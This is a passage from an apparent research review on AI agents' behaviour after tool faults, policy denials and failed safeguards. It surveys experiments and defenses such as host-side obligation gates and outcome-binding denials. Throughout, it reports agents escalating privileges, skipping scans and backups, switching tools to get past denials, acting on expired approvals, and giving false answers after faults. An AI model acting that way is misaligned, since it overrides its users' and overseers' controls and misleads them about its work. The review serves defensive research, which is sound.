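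Reporting is also selective. A developer who loses a database is likely to file an issue, while one whose agent read a few unrelated files may never notice. Reported incidents therefore tend to be more severe than typical ones, and many unnoticed failures are left out. Jha and colleagues cite an April 2026 post on X reporting that an agent had destroyed production data. Readers can learn of a danger from such a post, but not how many other agents worked on production data that month without harm. A company that hosts agents could calculate the rate of such incidents from its own logs, which also record the runs where nothing went wrong.

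Experiments give a rate for each error, but researchers choose the errors, the tools and the permissions. *Agent Meltdowns* shows that a missing file often leads GPT-5 to search where it shouldn't, and the GitHub study shows that real users lose code and data. Neither gives the probability that an agent will do serious damage on an ordinary working day.

### Trained persistence or reasonable inference

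Jha and colleagues suspect that training causes this behavior. Agents appear to be good at finishing tasks because developers reward them for it, but they have had much less training in how to stop when they are blocked. On this view, an agent treats an error as another obstacle and gives little weight to the consequences of getting past it.

Another explanation is that a failure gives the agent a good reason to try something else. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated errors make an agent less confident in its low-privilege tools. That can be perfectly sensible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared problem has disabled all of the low-privilege tools, and that otherwise each one has a 20% chance of a temporary error. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a shared problem after one tool fails is

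0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%

and after a second tool fails it is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2²) ≈ 74%

An agent with no special drive to finish would therefore have more reason to switch tools after the second failure, as GPT-5.2 did. But the calculation is only about which tool is likely to work, so it doesn't justify skipping the enrollment rules.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If agents are mainly drawing inferences, they should retry when an error message describes the problem as temporary, and different models should respond similarly to the same messages. Once agents know which tools are more powerful, they should also avoid those tools when a simple retry would do. If trained persistence is the main cause, agents should keep going even when the evidence favors waiting. They should behave better when reporting the failure counts as finishing the task and worse when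 pressured to continue, and differently trained models should respond differently to the same error.

Most of the evidence so far fits persistence better. The errors in ToolPrivBench are temporary, and many of the messages include advice to retry. In one run, an agent received an error from a publishing service with instructions to try again in 120 seconds, but it reasoned that an administrator's override might work and used it. Labels mostly delayed such choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 received the same three errors, and one usually stopped while the other usually escalated. In *Agent Meltdowns*, the lowest rate was on the task where the agent could simply report the error.

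The Claude Code pilot more directly tested pressure to continue. Half of its runs used a mode in which the host keeps the agent working until it reaches a goal. Those runs had 52 medium- and high-severity behaviors, compared with 39 in the other half, which used the same model and tasks. With 40 runs in each group, this result is only suggestive.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, show that further training can change how a model responds to failure. They trained a small model on 1,500 tasks to avoid using more authority than necessary. Its use of excess authority on their own tests fell from 4.6% of runs to 0.8%, but its ToolPrivBench rate barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%. They then added 400 tasks, half of which resembled ToolPrivBench's situations, including temporary failures and tempting shortcuts. The ToolPrivBench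 rate fell to 38.1%, and the model completed slightly more tasks than before. Models therefore seem to need specific training in restraint after an error. The result doesn't prove that rewards for persistence caused the problem, since training can also correct faults with other causes.

What an agent infers about the fault probably still affects when it switches tools, even if training determines how far it will go. A sharper experiment would keep the task and tools the same and vary only what the agent knows about the fault, for instance by telling some agents reliably when the tool will work again. If those agents waited, better error messages could fix much of the problem. If they switched anyway, developers would need to change the training or remove the high-privilege tools.

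## When a protective step fails and the task goes on

In most of the experiments so far, the agent needed the failed tool to do its task. When a safeguard fails instead, the agent may be able to continue without a substitute. In the upload example, the upload tool still works after the scanner times out, so the agent can go ahead with the upload.

That would be protection loss. Ma and colleagues use the word "obligation" for a condition that must hold before a sensitive action takes effect. A scanner failure leaves the scan obligation in force. Let *O* be the set of obligations that apply to an action, and let *U* be the ones still outstanding:

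*U* = { *o* in *O* : the host has no valid evidence for *o* at this moment }

Protection loss occurs when the action takes effect while *U* is not empty. For the upload, *O* contains the scan and the authorization. If the agent has confirmed authorization, *U* contains only the scan. Uploading a harmless report unscanned still counts as protection loss, because nobody knew that it was harmless.

Because of the words "at this moment", a backup made after an edit doesn't count. The backup obligation was still in *U* when the edit took effect.

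The designer decides whether a protective step is required. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that logs a file's contents before each change so that the user can undo it. The log is "best-effort", so if OpenDev can't write to it, the agent records the failure and carries on. That is reasonable for a convenience, and OpenDev also keeps separate snapshots of the project. But a user who regards the log as a required backup would lose protection in that case, even though the agent broke no rule.

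### Safeguards dropped with and without a fault

In a November 2026 study, Ma and colleagues measured protection loss in 756 runs with seven models. They wrote twelve task templates, four each for file changes, uploads and database queries. The agents' written instructions included the protective steps, but the host did not enforce them. Each model attempted each task three times each with no faults, random faults, and faults aimed at the protective service. The researchers judged the results from the files, uploads and queries rather than the agents' reports.

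| Condition | Lost protection, all causes | Lost it after a fault | Lost it otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 33.5% | – | 33.5% |
| Random faults | 37.2% | 3.6% | 33.6% |
| Faults aimed at the protective service | 49.4% | 16.5% | 32.9% |

The last column is the difference between the other two. In every condition, agents lost protection in about a third of runs for reasons other than the faults, and the faults added to that. Even when the faults hit the protective service, they accounted for only about a third of the losses, so fixing recovery alone would not prevent most of them.

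Of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault, 39 still completed the task.

The averages combine models with very different results. With aimed faults, protection loss rose by 58 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 28 for GPT-4o mini and 22 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek Flash kept its protection in all 36 runs. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard after a fault, but it had skipped the safeguards from the start in 25 of its 36 runs. It completed no task with protection intact. Counting only losses after a fault would give both DeepSeek Flash and GPT-4.1 mini a perfect score.

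Database queries had the highest rate of loss after aimed faults (22%), followed by uploads (18%) and file changes (10%). The task with the highest rate (29%) was uploading a bundle that the agent first had to derive from other files. Each task had only about 21 runs, so much of the variation between tasks could be chance.

The study gives little evidence of how often the best current models would do this. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and the two GPT-4.1 models from 2025, and most of the others are also older or cheaper. The twelve templates are a small sample of what agents do.

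Stronger models, however, have skipped required steps even when nothing had failed. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in simulated retail and airline customer service. The rules set the order of steps, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening an order. GPT-5 followed the rules 83.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 77.4%. The researchers then added a system that checks each proposed call and has the model generate a new one if the call would break a rule. Both models then followed the rules 100% of the time, and the share of tasks they completed within the rules rose by about four percentage points.

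### Repeated failures and clearer notices

If agents drop safeguards because they misunderstand a failure, a better description of the failure should help. Ma and colleagues tested this in another 1,296 runs with four of the models. They varied how often the protective service failed, how the host described the failure, and what proof the host supplied.

DeepSeek V4 Pro lost protection after a fault in 7 of 36 runs when the service failed once, 16 when it could fail twice and 20 when it could fail three times. These figures are close to what a constant risk at each failure would produce. A 24% chance of giving up on the safeguard each time gives

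1 − 0.76ⁿ = 24%, 42% and 56% for *n* = 1, 2 and 3

compared with the observed 19%, 44% and 56%. The model may therefore be no more impatient after the third failure than after the first.

Qwen Plus showed no such trend, with 13, 10 and 11 losses. In the condition with up to three failures, all 11 losses came after the first failure, so further failures made no difference. A safeguard that recovers quickly is therefore little better for a model like this than one that stays unavailable.

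Clearer wording of the fault report barely helped. Agents lost protection after a fault in 30% of runs when the host reported an explicit failure, 31% when it reported an incomplete check and 34% when it reported an unknown status. The ranking of the three wordings also varied between models. DeepSeek Flash, which had kept protection in every earlier run with an aimed fault, lost it in 6 of 36 runs with the unknown status.

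The researchers also gave agents evidence cryptographically signed by the host and a tool to verify it. This reduced DeepSeek Flash's losses from six to zero, but GPT-4o mini still dropped protection in at least a third of its runs. In 68 runs, agents planned unprotected actions after the verification tool had correctly reported that protection was missing. Every loss came after the model had received the failure message and replied again, so the host was not just finishing calls already in the queue. Better error messages alone are evidently not enough for these models.

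### Keeping the obligation when the plan changes

ARGUS, Ma and colleagues' defense, moves the obligations from the agent's instructions to the host. A developer specifies what must be true before each kind of sensitive action. These rules don't name particular tools, so the agent can switch scanners, but it can't skip the scan by changing its plan.

The host then keeps evidence for each obligation. For an upload, the evidence covers a particular requester, file path and destination, and a digest of the file's contents, a short code that changes if the file does. If the file is edited after a scan, it must be scanned again. Merely attempting a scan does not count as evidence. For a backup, the host checks for a separate copy that matches the original byte for byte, since a backup tool could report success without having made one.

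After a failure, the agent can submit a new plan for a trial run. The host carries out the plan on copies of the files and checks the obligations before every step. A plan that edits a file before backing it up fails at the edit. For database queries, the trial uses an empty database to test a query's structure without reading anyone's data. A plan that passes receives a single-use identifier, which becomes invalid if the files or permissions change. The trial doesn't create real evidence, so the agent still has to run the actual scan.

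Finally, the host checks the obligations again just before each real action, whether the agent is following an approved plan or calling a tool directly. If any are unmet, the host blocks the action and reports to the agent what is missing.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) checks the order of an agent's steps before any tool runs. The model writes its whole plan as a restricted program, and the system tests the program's possible paths, including branches and loops, against rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating the order in which things must happen. Some rules must still be checked at run time because they depend on values the agent learns only then, such as a file's contents.

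A third design addresses untrustworthy failure reports. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for groups of agents under a central planner, where a malicious agent could use its failure report to steer the new plan. The failing agent must choose a reason from a fixed list, and the planner sees only that reason from it. The planner can change only unfinished steps, and every repaired plan must satisfy the original policies. With two GPT-5.6 models, the system blocked 92% and 88% of attack trials, while an undefended system blocked 35% and 48%. It completed 64% and 66% of ordinary tasks, more than an earlier defense, but did worse on some tasks because the fixed reasons left out details that would have helped the planner.

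### Blocking, and blocking with help

To measure the downsides of enforcement, Ma and colleagues tested four models on the twelve templates in another 864 runs. A third of the runs had no defense. In another third, the host blocked unprotected actions with a generic message. In the final third, the host also told the agent what was missing and how to recover. All three groups had the same tools. In half of each group's runs, the first three calls to the protective service failed.

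All 97 protection losses happened in runs without a defense. The 576 runs with enforcement had none, as expected if the gate works and every action passes through it. This confirms that the researchers built the gate correctly for these tasks, but it doesn't show how a gate would perform with tools its designers had not considered.

When protective steps failed, undefended agents often finished tasks without the protection. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished all 36 tasks, but only 19 with protection intact, and Qwen Plus finished 30 of 36, with only 7 protected. Blocking stopped the unprotected actions but left some models with many unfinished tasks. GPT-4o mini completed only 9 of 35 tasks (26%) when blocking came with a generic message, and 21 of 33 (64%) when it came with recovery help. With the same change, DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 (78%) to all 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro had little to gain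 because it finished nearly every task with blocking alone, and Qwen Plus improved only slightly. In a matched comparison, the gain for DeepSeek Flash was clearly more than chance, but the gain for GPT-4o mini could have been chance.

The trial run seems to have contributed little. The host approved only 23 plans in the whole experiment, and agents carried out 21 of them. Most of the benefit must have come from the gate and its explanations, so a developer could probably get much of it from those two parts alone. Information that had done little to make agents safer in the earlier experiment helped some of them finish once the host blocked the unsafe route.

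### Checking at the moment of effect

An earlier check can go out of date. An agent might confirm that it is authorized to upload a report, spend ten minutes looking for a working scanner, and upload the report after the report's owner has withdrawn permission. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

Ma and colleagues tested this gap with scripted cases in which no model chose the steps. A version of the host that relied on its authorization from the start of the session allowed all 112 actions whose authorization had since expired, changed or become impossible to confirm. A version that rechecked authorization at each sensitive action rejected all 112 and still allowed recovery where authorization remained valid. In a payment test, raising a fee from 20 to 21 invalidated the earlier approval, even though the new fee was within the permitted limit.

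Measures that only narrow the gap between checking and acting are less effective. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) combined three of them: rewriting the user's prompt, monitoring for changes, and merging the tool that checks with the tool that acts. On a benchmark of 66 tasks, the share of runs with a vulnerable gap fell only from 12% to 8%.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows why even a last-second recheck can fail. In 12 test cases, a service should have refused the action. It refused none without a check and three with a recheck just before the action. The recheck missed every change that happened between it and the action, as well as six cases in which it didn't examine the relevant evidence. When the service combined a check of the full evidence and the write in a single locked operation, so that nothing could change in between, it refused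 all 12 and also allowed all 12 legitimate actions.

The host must also confirm that all the evidence applies to the same action. Suppose a manager approves version 1 of the report for upload. The agent revises it, and a second manager approves version 2 but then withdraws the approval. The first approval is still active and version 2 is the current version, so a host that checks these facts separately would allow the upload, even though no active approval covers version 2. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single complete justification for the exact action.

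These experiments included newer models, which made far fewer unauthorized changes when they knew what had changed. In one test, partway through a task, the owner withdrew an approval or changed a condition the approval depended on. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Sonnet 5.5 in none. When the agents had to look up the status themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol usually did and made only two unauthorized changes, but Sonnet 5.5 looked in only 12 runs and made 22 unauthorized changes.

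Agents can also invalidate their own approvals. In another test, a person approved two changes to the current version of a ticket, and each of five models then sent both changes in one message. The first change created a new version, so the approval for the second no longer applied. LangChain, a common framework for building agents, made the second change anyway in all five cases. With a check at the moment a change would take effect, the service refused the second change every time.

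### Where the guarantee ends

A gate protects only the actions that pass through it. Ma and colleagues' guarantee excludes tools that the developer hasn't connected to ARGUS, as well as transactions spread across several services. It also depends on the rules being correct and on nothing changing between the final check and the action.

Products often have a safeguard on one route but not on another. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), from the cloud hosting company Railway, describes an example. Customers who deleted stored data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through its API, the interface for other software, were immediate. Railway extended the undo period to the API after an AI agent deleted a production database.

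Claude Code takes snapshots so that users can undo the agent's edits, but Anthropic warns that they cover only changes made with the file-editing tools. They don't cover changes made by shell commands or by most subagents, which are helper agents that work on part of a task. If an editing tool returns an error and the agent makes the same change with a shell command, the user may be unable to undo it.

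A mandatory check also helps only if it catches unsafe actions. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) tested agents that set power limits on an electricity grid, with a checking tool that was voluntary in some runs and mandatory in others. Requiring the check made little difference, since the agents nearly always used it anyway. Violations fell from 12 to 10 for one model and from 14 to 11 for another, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the violations came from settings the checker had approved, mostly because of errors in the grid's wiring records. A stronger test signal helped far more. With the weaker signal, 44 of 135 approved settings were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 with the stronger one.

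Some safety steps are required only after the sensitive action. An agent that decrypts a customer file to repair it must delete the readable copy afterward. A gate that blocks unsafe actions can't enforce this, because the agent may never take another action for it to block. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that such omissions are common. Among coding runs by the model GLM-5.3 that produced working software, 57% left out a required safety step and 30% included a forbidden action.

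Asking another model to find the missing steps is unreliable. The best of 14 existing models identified only 49% of them, and one that Feng and colleagues trained for the purpose identified 58%. When the developer knows in advance that the decrypted copy of a file must be deleted, the host could record that obligation when the agent decrypts the file, and not mark the task as finished until the copy is gone.

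## Telling a fault from a denial

An agent may try another route after a fault, but only if that route has the same effect. After a denial, it should drop the goal and tell the user, because every other route ends in the same forbidden result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which an upload of a report to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check denied this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do. Another internal folder might have been fine, but publishing would have exposed the report to everyone.

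### How hosts return a denial

Agents often have only a message's wording to tell a fault from a denial. Lian and colleagues confirmed in the source code of three hosts (OpenAI's Agents SDK, Google's Gemini CLI, and Codex) that a denial reaches the model as ordinary text, just like a tool error. In Codex, this applied to calls blocked by a hook, a check that a developer adds. Gemini CLI records internally that a call violated the policy, but doesn't pass that label to the model. The Agents SDK also drops the error flag that the Model Context Protocol attaches to failed calls.

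Hosts can also mistake a denial for a fault. Some organizations check the content of every request to Claude Code against their own policy. Anthropic says that older versions of Claude Code could retry a denied request, even on a fallback model, before showing the user the denial. Newer versions don't, because the denial is about the content of the request, not the model.

Some errors are ambiguous even to the host. A "403 forbidden" reply may be a fault, because the credential has expired, or a denial, because its owner lacks permission. If a script supplies the credential, Claude Code runs the script again and retries with the new credential. This is reasonable because a renewed credential normally carries the same authority as the old one. That reasoning doesn't extend to a different credential. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that hit an authentication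 error and started searching for other credentials, which may have been meant for other tasks.

### The same task with a different reason

Lian and colleagues tested whether agents respond to the reason for a failure by changing only the stated reason and keeping the task and tools the same. They wrote 43 scenarios about files, email, payments, cloud settings, code and personal records. In each one, the agent's first tool call fails, and a second tool could produce the same effect. The error message describes a denial by the host's policy, describes a technical fault, or gives no reason. A script checks whether the agent used the second tool to produce the effect.

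The table shows how often nine models switched to the second tool when the message gave no advice about what to do next. It covers the 35 scenarios with ordinary requests, and nearly every model ran each scenario five times. It leaves out the other eight, where the request itself was improper, such as deleting one's own access log.

| Model | Switched after a denial | Switched after a fault | Switched when no reason was given |
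|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 38% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22% | 50% | 49% |
| GPT-5 nano | 15% | 65% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4% | 21% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 53% | 55% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6% | 27% | 27% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30% | 67% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 18% | 55% | 50% |

All nine models switched more often when the message described a fault than when it described a denial, with gaps ranging from 9 percentage points to 50. On average, they switched after 16% of denials and 44% of faults, so they responded to the reason for the failure, but not reliably. They treated an unexplained failure much like a fault. So these agents look for another route by default, and the wording of a denial makes them less likely to do so.

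The three models that switched least after a denial also switched least after a fault. They seem to be cautious about changing tools in general, rather than especially good at recognizing a denial. GPT-5 nano was best at telling faults from denials but still produced the forbidden effect in 15% of its denial runs. The severity of the action didn't reduce switching much. In the 24 high-risk scenarios, which included exporting all customer records and disabling multi-factor authentication, the nine models switched after 20% of denials.

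All nine models were low-cost, and three (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek Flash) ran with reasoning switched off. More capable models may do better. In the approval tests described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always stopped when notified that an approval no longer held. The gap between denials and faults may therefore differ in size for the models that companies use for important work.

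### Denials that bind the outcome

Recovery advice in tool messages can greatly weaken the distinction between faults and denials, so Lian and colleagues tested their defenses with such advice present. A defense had to stop agents from carrying out denied actions while still letting them recover from faults. The table pools results from four of the nine models.

| Defense | High-risk denials where the agent produced the effect anyway | Faults where the agent used the permitted alternative |
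|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 83% |
| An instruction not to work around denials | 39% | 71% |
| The same instruction, plus permission to recover from faults | 46% | 80% |
| A labelled denial that states its scope | 44% | 77% |
| A second model that reviews later calls | 7% | 9% |
| No recovery advice in denials | 18% | 82% |
| A denial that binds the outcome for the session | 0% | 81% |
| The last two together | 0% | 82% |

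The instruction also made agents more hesitant after faults. Adding explicit permission to recover from faults restored most of the recovery but reduced safety somewhat. The labelled denial explicitly covered the effect "by any tool, for the rest of the session". The label worked well for GPT-6 Luna, which fell from 72% to 26%, but GPT-4o mini stayed at 96%.

The second model, or guard, was GPT-4o mini. Its instructions allowed agents to switch tools after a fault, but it blocked 88% of the calls it reviewed after faults and 90% of those after denials. It had to infer the reason for the failure from the same text the agent saw, and when in doubt it usually blocked the call. A more capable guard might do better.

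Suppose that one failure in ten is a denial, and that agents switch at the average rates from the first table. Out of 1,000 failures, they would switch after about 400 of the 900 faults and 16 of the 100 denials. A guard that blocked every switch would prevent 16 forbidden actions and about 400 legitimate ones. The host can avoid blocking the legitimate ones because it can identify which of its own messages were denials.

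The defense that binds the outcome uses this knowledge. When the host denies a call, it records the call's effect and refuses every later call in the session that would have the same effect, whichever tool the agent chooses. The 0% follows from this design, so it isn't evidence about the models. The informative result is that the defense hardly affected recovery and refused no calls in 516 runs with faults. When denials left out recovery advice, the host had to refuse a later call in 15% of denial runs, compared with 61% when they included it.

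Recognizing a call's effect is the difficult part. In the experiment, the host used the same test that scored each scenario, so it couldn't miss a forbidden call. A real host would have to identify, for example, that emailing a report and sharing a link to it both send it outside the organization. ARGUS, the gate described earlier, has to recognize sensitive actions in the same way. Most policies aren't written in terms of effects. Of the 468 rules for blocking shell commands that Lian and colleagues found in public Gemini CLI policy files, 437 matched the text of a command. In a smaller test with real software, a rule for one tool left other ways to write to the protected folder, while a rule for every tool that could write there kept the file out in all 60 runs.

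### How much to explain

Designers disagree about how much to tell the agent when a call is denied. *KAIJU* (2026) describes a host that returns only a generic error, so that the model can't learn where the policy's limits are and probe them. Agents in the results above treated unexplained failures like faults, so in an ordinary agent loop a generic error would probably encourage more attempts. KAIJU reduces this risk by having the model plan its calls before the host checks any of them.

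*APPA* (2026) describes a design in which denials list the routes the policy permits, such as passing the data through a registered sanitizer first. The agent still gets advice on how to recover, but only through routes that the policy's author has already approved.

*AC4A* (2026) lets the operator choose how an agent handles a denial. It recommends the "Ask" and "Skip" modes, with permissions the user creates by hand, as the most secure arrangement. In "YOLO" mode, a language model automatically grants the missing permission and the agent retries until the action succeeds. A denial then only delays the action, as a timeout would, and the paper warns that this mode offers no security beyond a log.

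Commercial coding agents mostly explain their denials. In Codex, a separate reviewer agent can decide on requests to go beyond the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the main agent receives the reason for a denial and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It may continue only with a "materially safer alternative", and otherwise has to stop and ask. If the reviewer times out, the main agent instead receives a message that the timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code gives similar instructions, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

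These limits stop an agent that keeps asking, but the reviewer in Codex checks only requests to cross a sandbox boundary, so it can't stop a workaround that the sandbox already allows.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that when Codex is denied an action within OpenAI, it finds an acceptable solution more than half the time. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, seven were denied. The agent continued by a safer route after four of those denials and asked the user after the other three. The coding tool Cursor also returns an explanation to the agent, and its checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews.

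A way to continue is important because some denials are mistakes. Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. If such errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 harmless actions is

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

If every denial ended the session, about a third of the sessions with a denial would stop for no good reason. A mistaken denial also does more harm if it forbids the outcome and not just the attempted action, because it then blocks every legitimate route to that outcome. Users therefore need a way to overrule a mistaken denial. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of the exact action that the reviewer denied. The retry still goes through review, and the approval doesn't extend to similar actions.

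### Coding agents under strict policies

Many security controls have the operating system make a command fail without issuing an explicit denial. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) tested 12 coding agents under such controls. Each agent attempted 89 command-line tasks three times under each of three policies. The loosest policy gave agents administrator rights and open network access. The middle one removed the administrator rights. The strictest also limited the network to a list of approved domains and made most of the file system read-only. The agents received no description of the policy, and a blocked website returned only a 403 error.

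Under the strictest policy, all 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose the most, by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate, at 18.3 points, and GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost, at 16%.

Seven of the tasks required something the policy forbade, so no agent could have completed them properly. On the other 82, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% of runs, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. But the researchers classified failed runs by length, so an agent that worked for a long time and then honestly reported the obstacle would not count as an early stop.

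Davidovich and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the strictest policy. Under the policy, the median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, while the success rate stayed at 84% on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Nearly all of the added cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling software from source when the usual download was blocked. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

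Some of this persistence was useful. On 32 of the 82 tasks, the standard solution no longer worked, but the researchers wrote another that complied with the policy. An agent that stopped at the first error would have failed those tasks unnecessarily. The policy forbade a particular method, such as installing a program in a system folder, but not the outcome of having the program available. On the seven impossible tasks, the agent should have stopped and reported the problem, but a bare error gave it no simple way to distinguish these tasks from the other 32. A host could help by stating whether a denial covers only the method or also the outcome.

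Developers can find many of the affected tasks in advance by running a known solution to each task under the planned policy. Where the known solution still worked, agents' success rate fell slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%, and the cost rose by 14%. Where it didn't, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and the cost was 2.6 times as high. These figures come from one benchmark, and the study did not measure whether the workarounds respected the purpose of the restrictions.

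### The same error delivered differently

Where an error appears in the conversation can also change what an agent does. Woo and colleagues tested this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Normally, the error appears only in the tool's result. In other versions of the test, the software that runs the model added a note that repeated the error and gave the right next step: retry, correct the call, or stop and tell the user.

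How the software reported an error could greatly affect whether the model stopped. After errors that the agent couldn't fix, such as a missing permission, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases when the error was only in the tool's result. It stopped in just 2% when the software deleted the failed call and attached a note about the error to the user's original request. When the software kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time. For a smaller Llama model, even a direct instruction not to call any more tools had no effect when attached to the original request, while a new message after the failed call worked in 59 of 60 cases.

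Woo and colleagues then tested the second arrangement on a coding agent that needed data from a service that refused access. The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and sent only one request in each. Without the added note, Qwen3-8B reported it in 67% of runs and Qwen3-32B in 50%, after an average of 7.7 and 3.8 requests respectively. The test was small, with six tasks for each model. In the larger experiments, keeping the failed call helped the Llama models far more than the others, and one Qwen model did slightly worse.

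The software also had to infer the type of error from its text. On a public benchmark of tool failures, it gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. Wrong guidance could cause harm if it presented a denial as a temporary fault and encouraged a retry. A version that had the exact type of each error completed 17 to 19 percentage points more of the failure tasks, even though it left its guidance in the tool's result.

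A host has this information for the denials it issues itself. It could put those denials, labelled as such, in a new message after the failed call. This might work better than leaving them in the tool's result, as Lian and colleagues did, but neither study tested it. GPT-4o mini's response to the label suggests that some models would still try another route, so the host would also need to block the outcome.

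## Failures that are not reported to the user

A user who reads only the agent's final reply won't learn of a failure unless the agent mentions it. In the upload example, "I uploaded the report" is true whether or not the scan ran.

A reply can be misleading because the agent didn't notice a failure. If the scanner stops after the first page but returns "clean", the agent may tell the user that the whole report is clean. An agent can also guess a result it never obtained, for example by saying that the report contains nothing sensitive after the scanner times out. It can also misreport what happened, for example by saying that it ran the scan when its own record shows a timeout. Leaving out a known failure that matters to the user is also misreporting.

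These failures give the user much the same false reassurance, but they need different remedies. Telling an agent to be honest won't help if it hasn't noticed that anything is wrong.

### A false total from half a file

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, give an example in which an agent had to report total revenue:

1. The agent read the data, but the tool returned only half of the rows, without an error.
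2. The agent added up the revenue in those rows and got $32,000.
3. It reported this as the "total revenue across all rows".

The correct total was $48,750, so the reported total left out about a third of the revenue. The arithmetic was right, and nothing in the reply gave the user a reason to doubt the total.

An error page can similarly pass for data. In the run described earlier, an agent analyzed a search engine page as a data set, even though the page's first line identified it as a web page. Jha and colleagues report that the agent also saved its output as a data file, so another program could later have used the meaningless figures as real data.

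### Faults with and without an error message

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how much an error message helps. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families worked on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. In most of the 1,920 trials, the test software caused one fault, which could be a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a wrong value in an otherwise normal result. For a wrong value, it might change a number by 20% to 60% or drop an item from a list. Another model, which didn't know which trials had a fault, judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

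Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. The three faults with an error message had rates within one percentage point of each other, although each calls for a different response. So the message seems to matter more than the type of fault.

Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where the call had worked. If the same share would have reported a problem whatever the tool returned, the wrong value alerted only

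(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 44%

of the other agents, compared with 88% for an error message. Agents may therefore miss a quiet fault more often than the 58.8% suggests.

Tests that check only the final state of files and records would barely detect this problem. Agents that received a wrong value reached the same final state as in a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched 63.3% of the time. A wrong value that the agent only reads may leave the database unchanged but still appear in the agent's answer to the user.

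Kraishan also told two versions of a Claude model to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. The share of wrong values they detected hardly changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. In earlier research, a short warning had helped models that only had to judge a single result. Kraishan suggests that such warnings may help less when an agent is also carrying out a plan.

The study can't distinguish failing to notice a wrong value from misreporting it, because an agent that recognized that the value was wrong but didn't mention it counts as not noticing. Kraishan first tried to identify agents that noticed an anomaly and explained it away, but the judging model and a human reviewer disagreed too often about those cases.

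This may also explain a surprising result about reasoning models, which reason step by step before they reply. They acknowledged problems 9.3 percentage points less often than similar models without this step, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Some may have recognized a fault without mentioning it. Kaynar and colleagues compared each model with and without step-by-step reasoning, and found that the share of runs ending in a false answer was 17.3% with it and 25.6% without it.

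### False answers after a fault

Kaynar and colleagues tested four models on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. They caused nine types of fault during the tasks and checked the agents' final answers against the correct results. The table covers 2,100 runs. A false answer is a wrong or unsupported result stated as fact. An honest failure is a run in which the agent reported the problem or gave no result.

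| Fault | Correct answer | False answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data missing | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Command failed | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
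| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

The rate of false answers also varied by model, from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 would score about the same on a benchmark that counted only correct answers (62.9% and 67.6%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave false answers more than three times as often.

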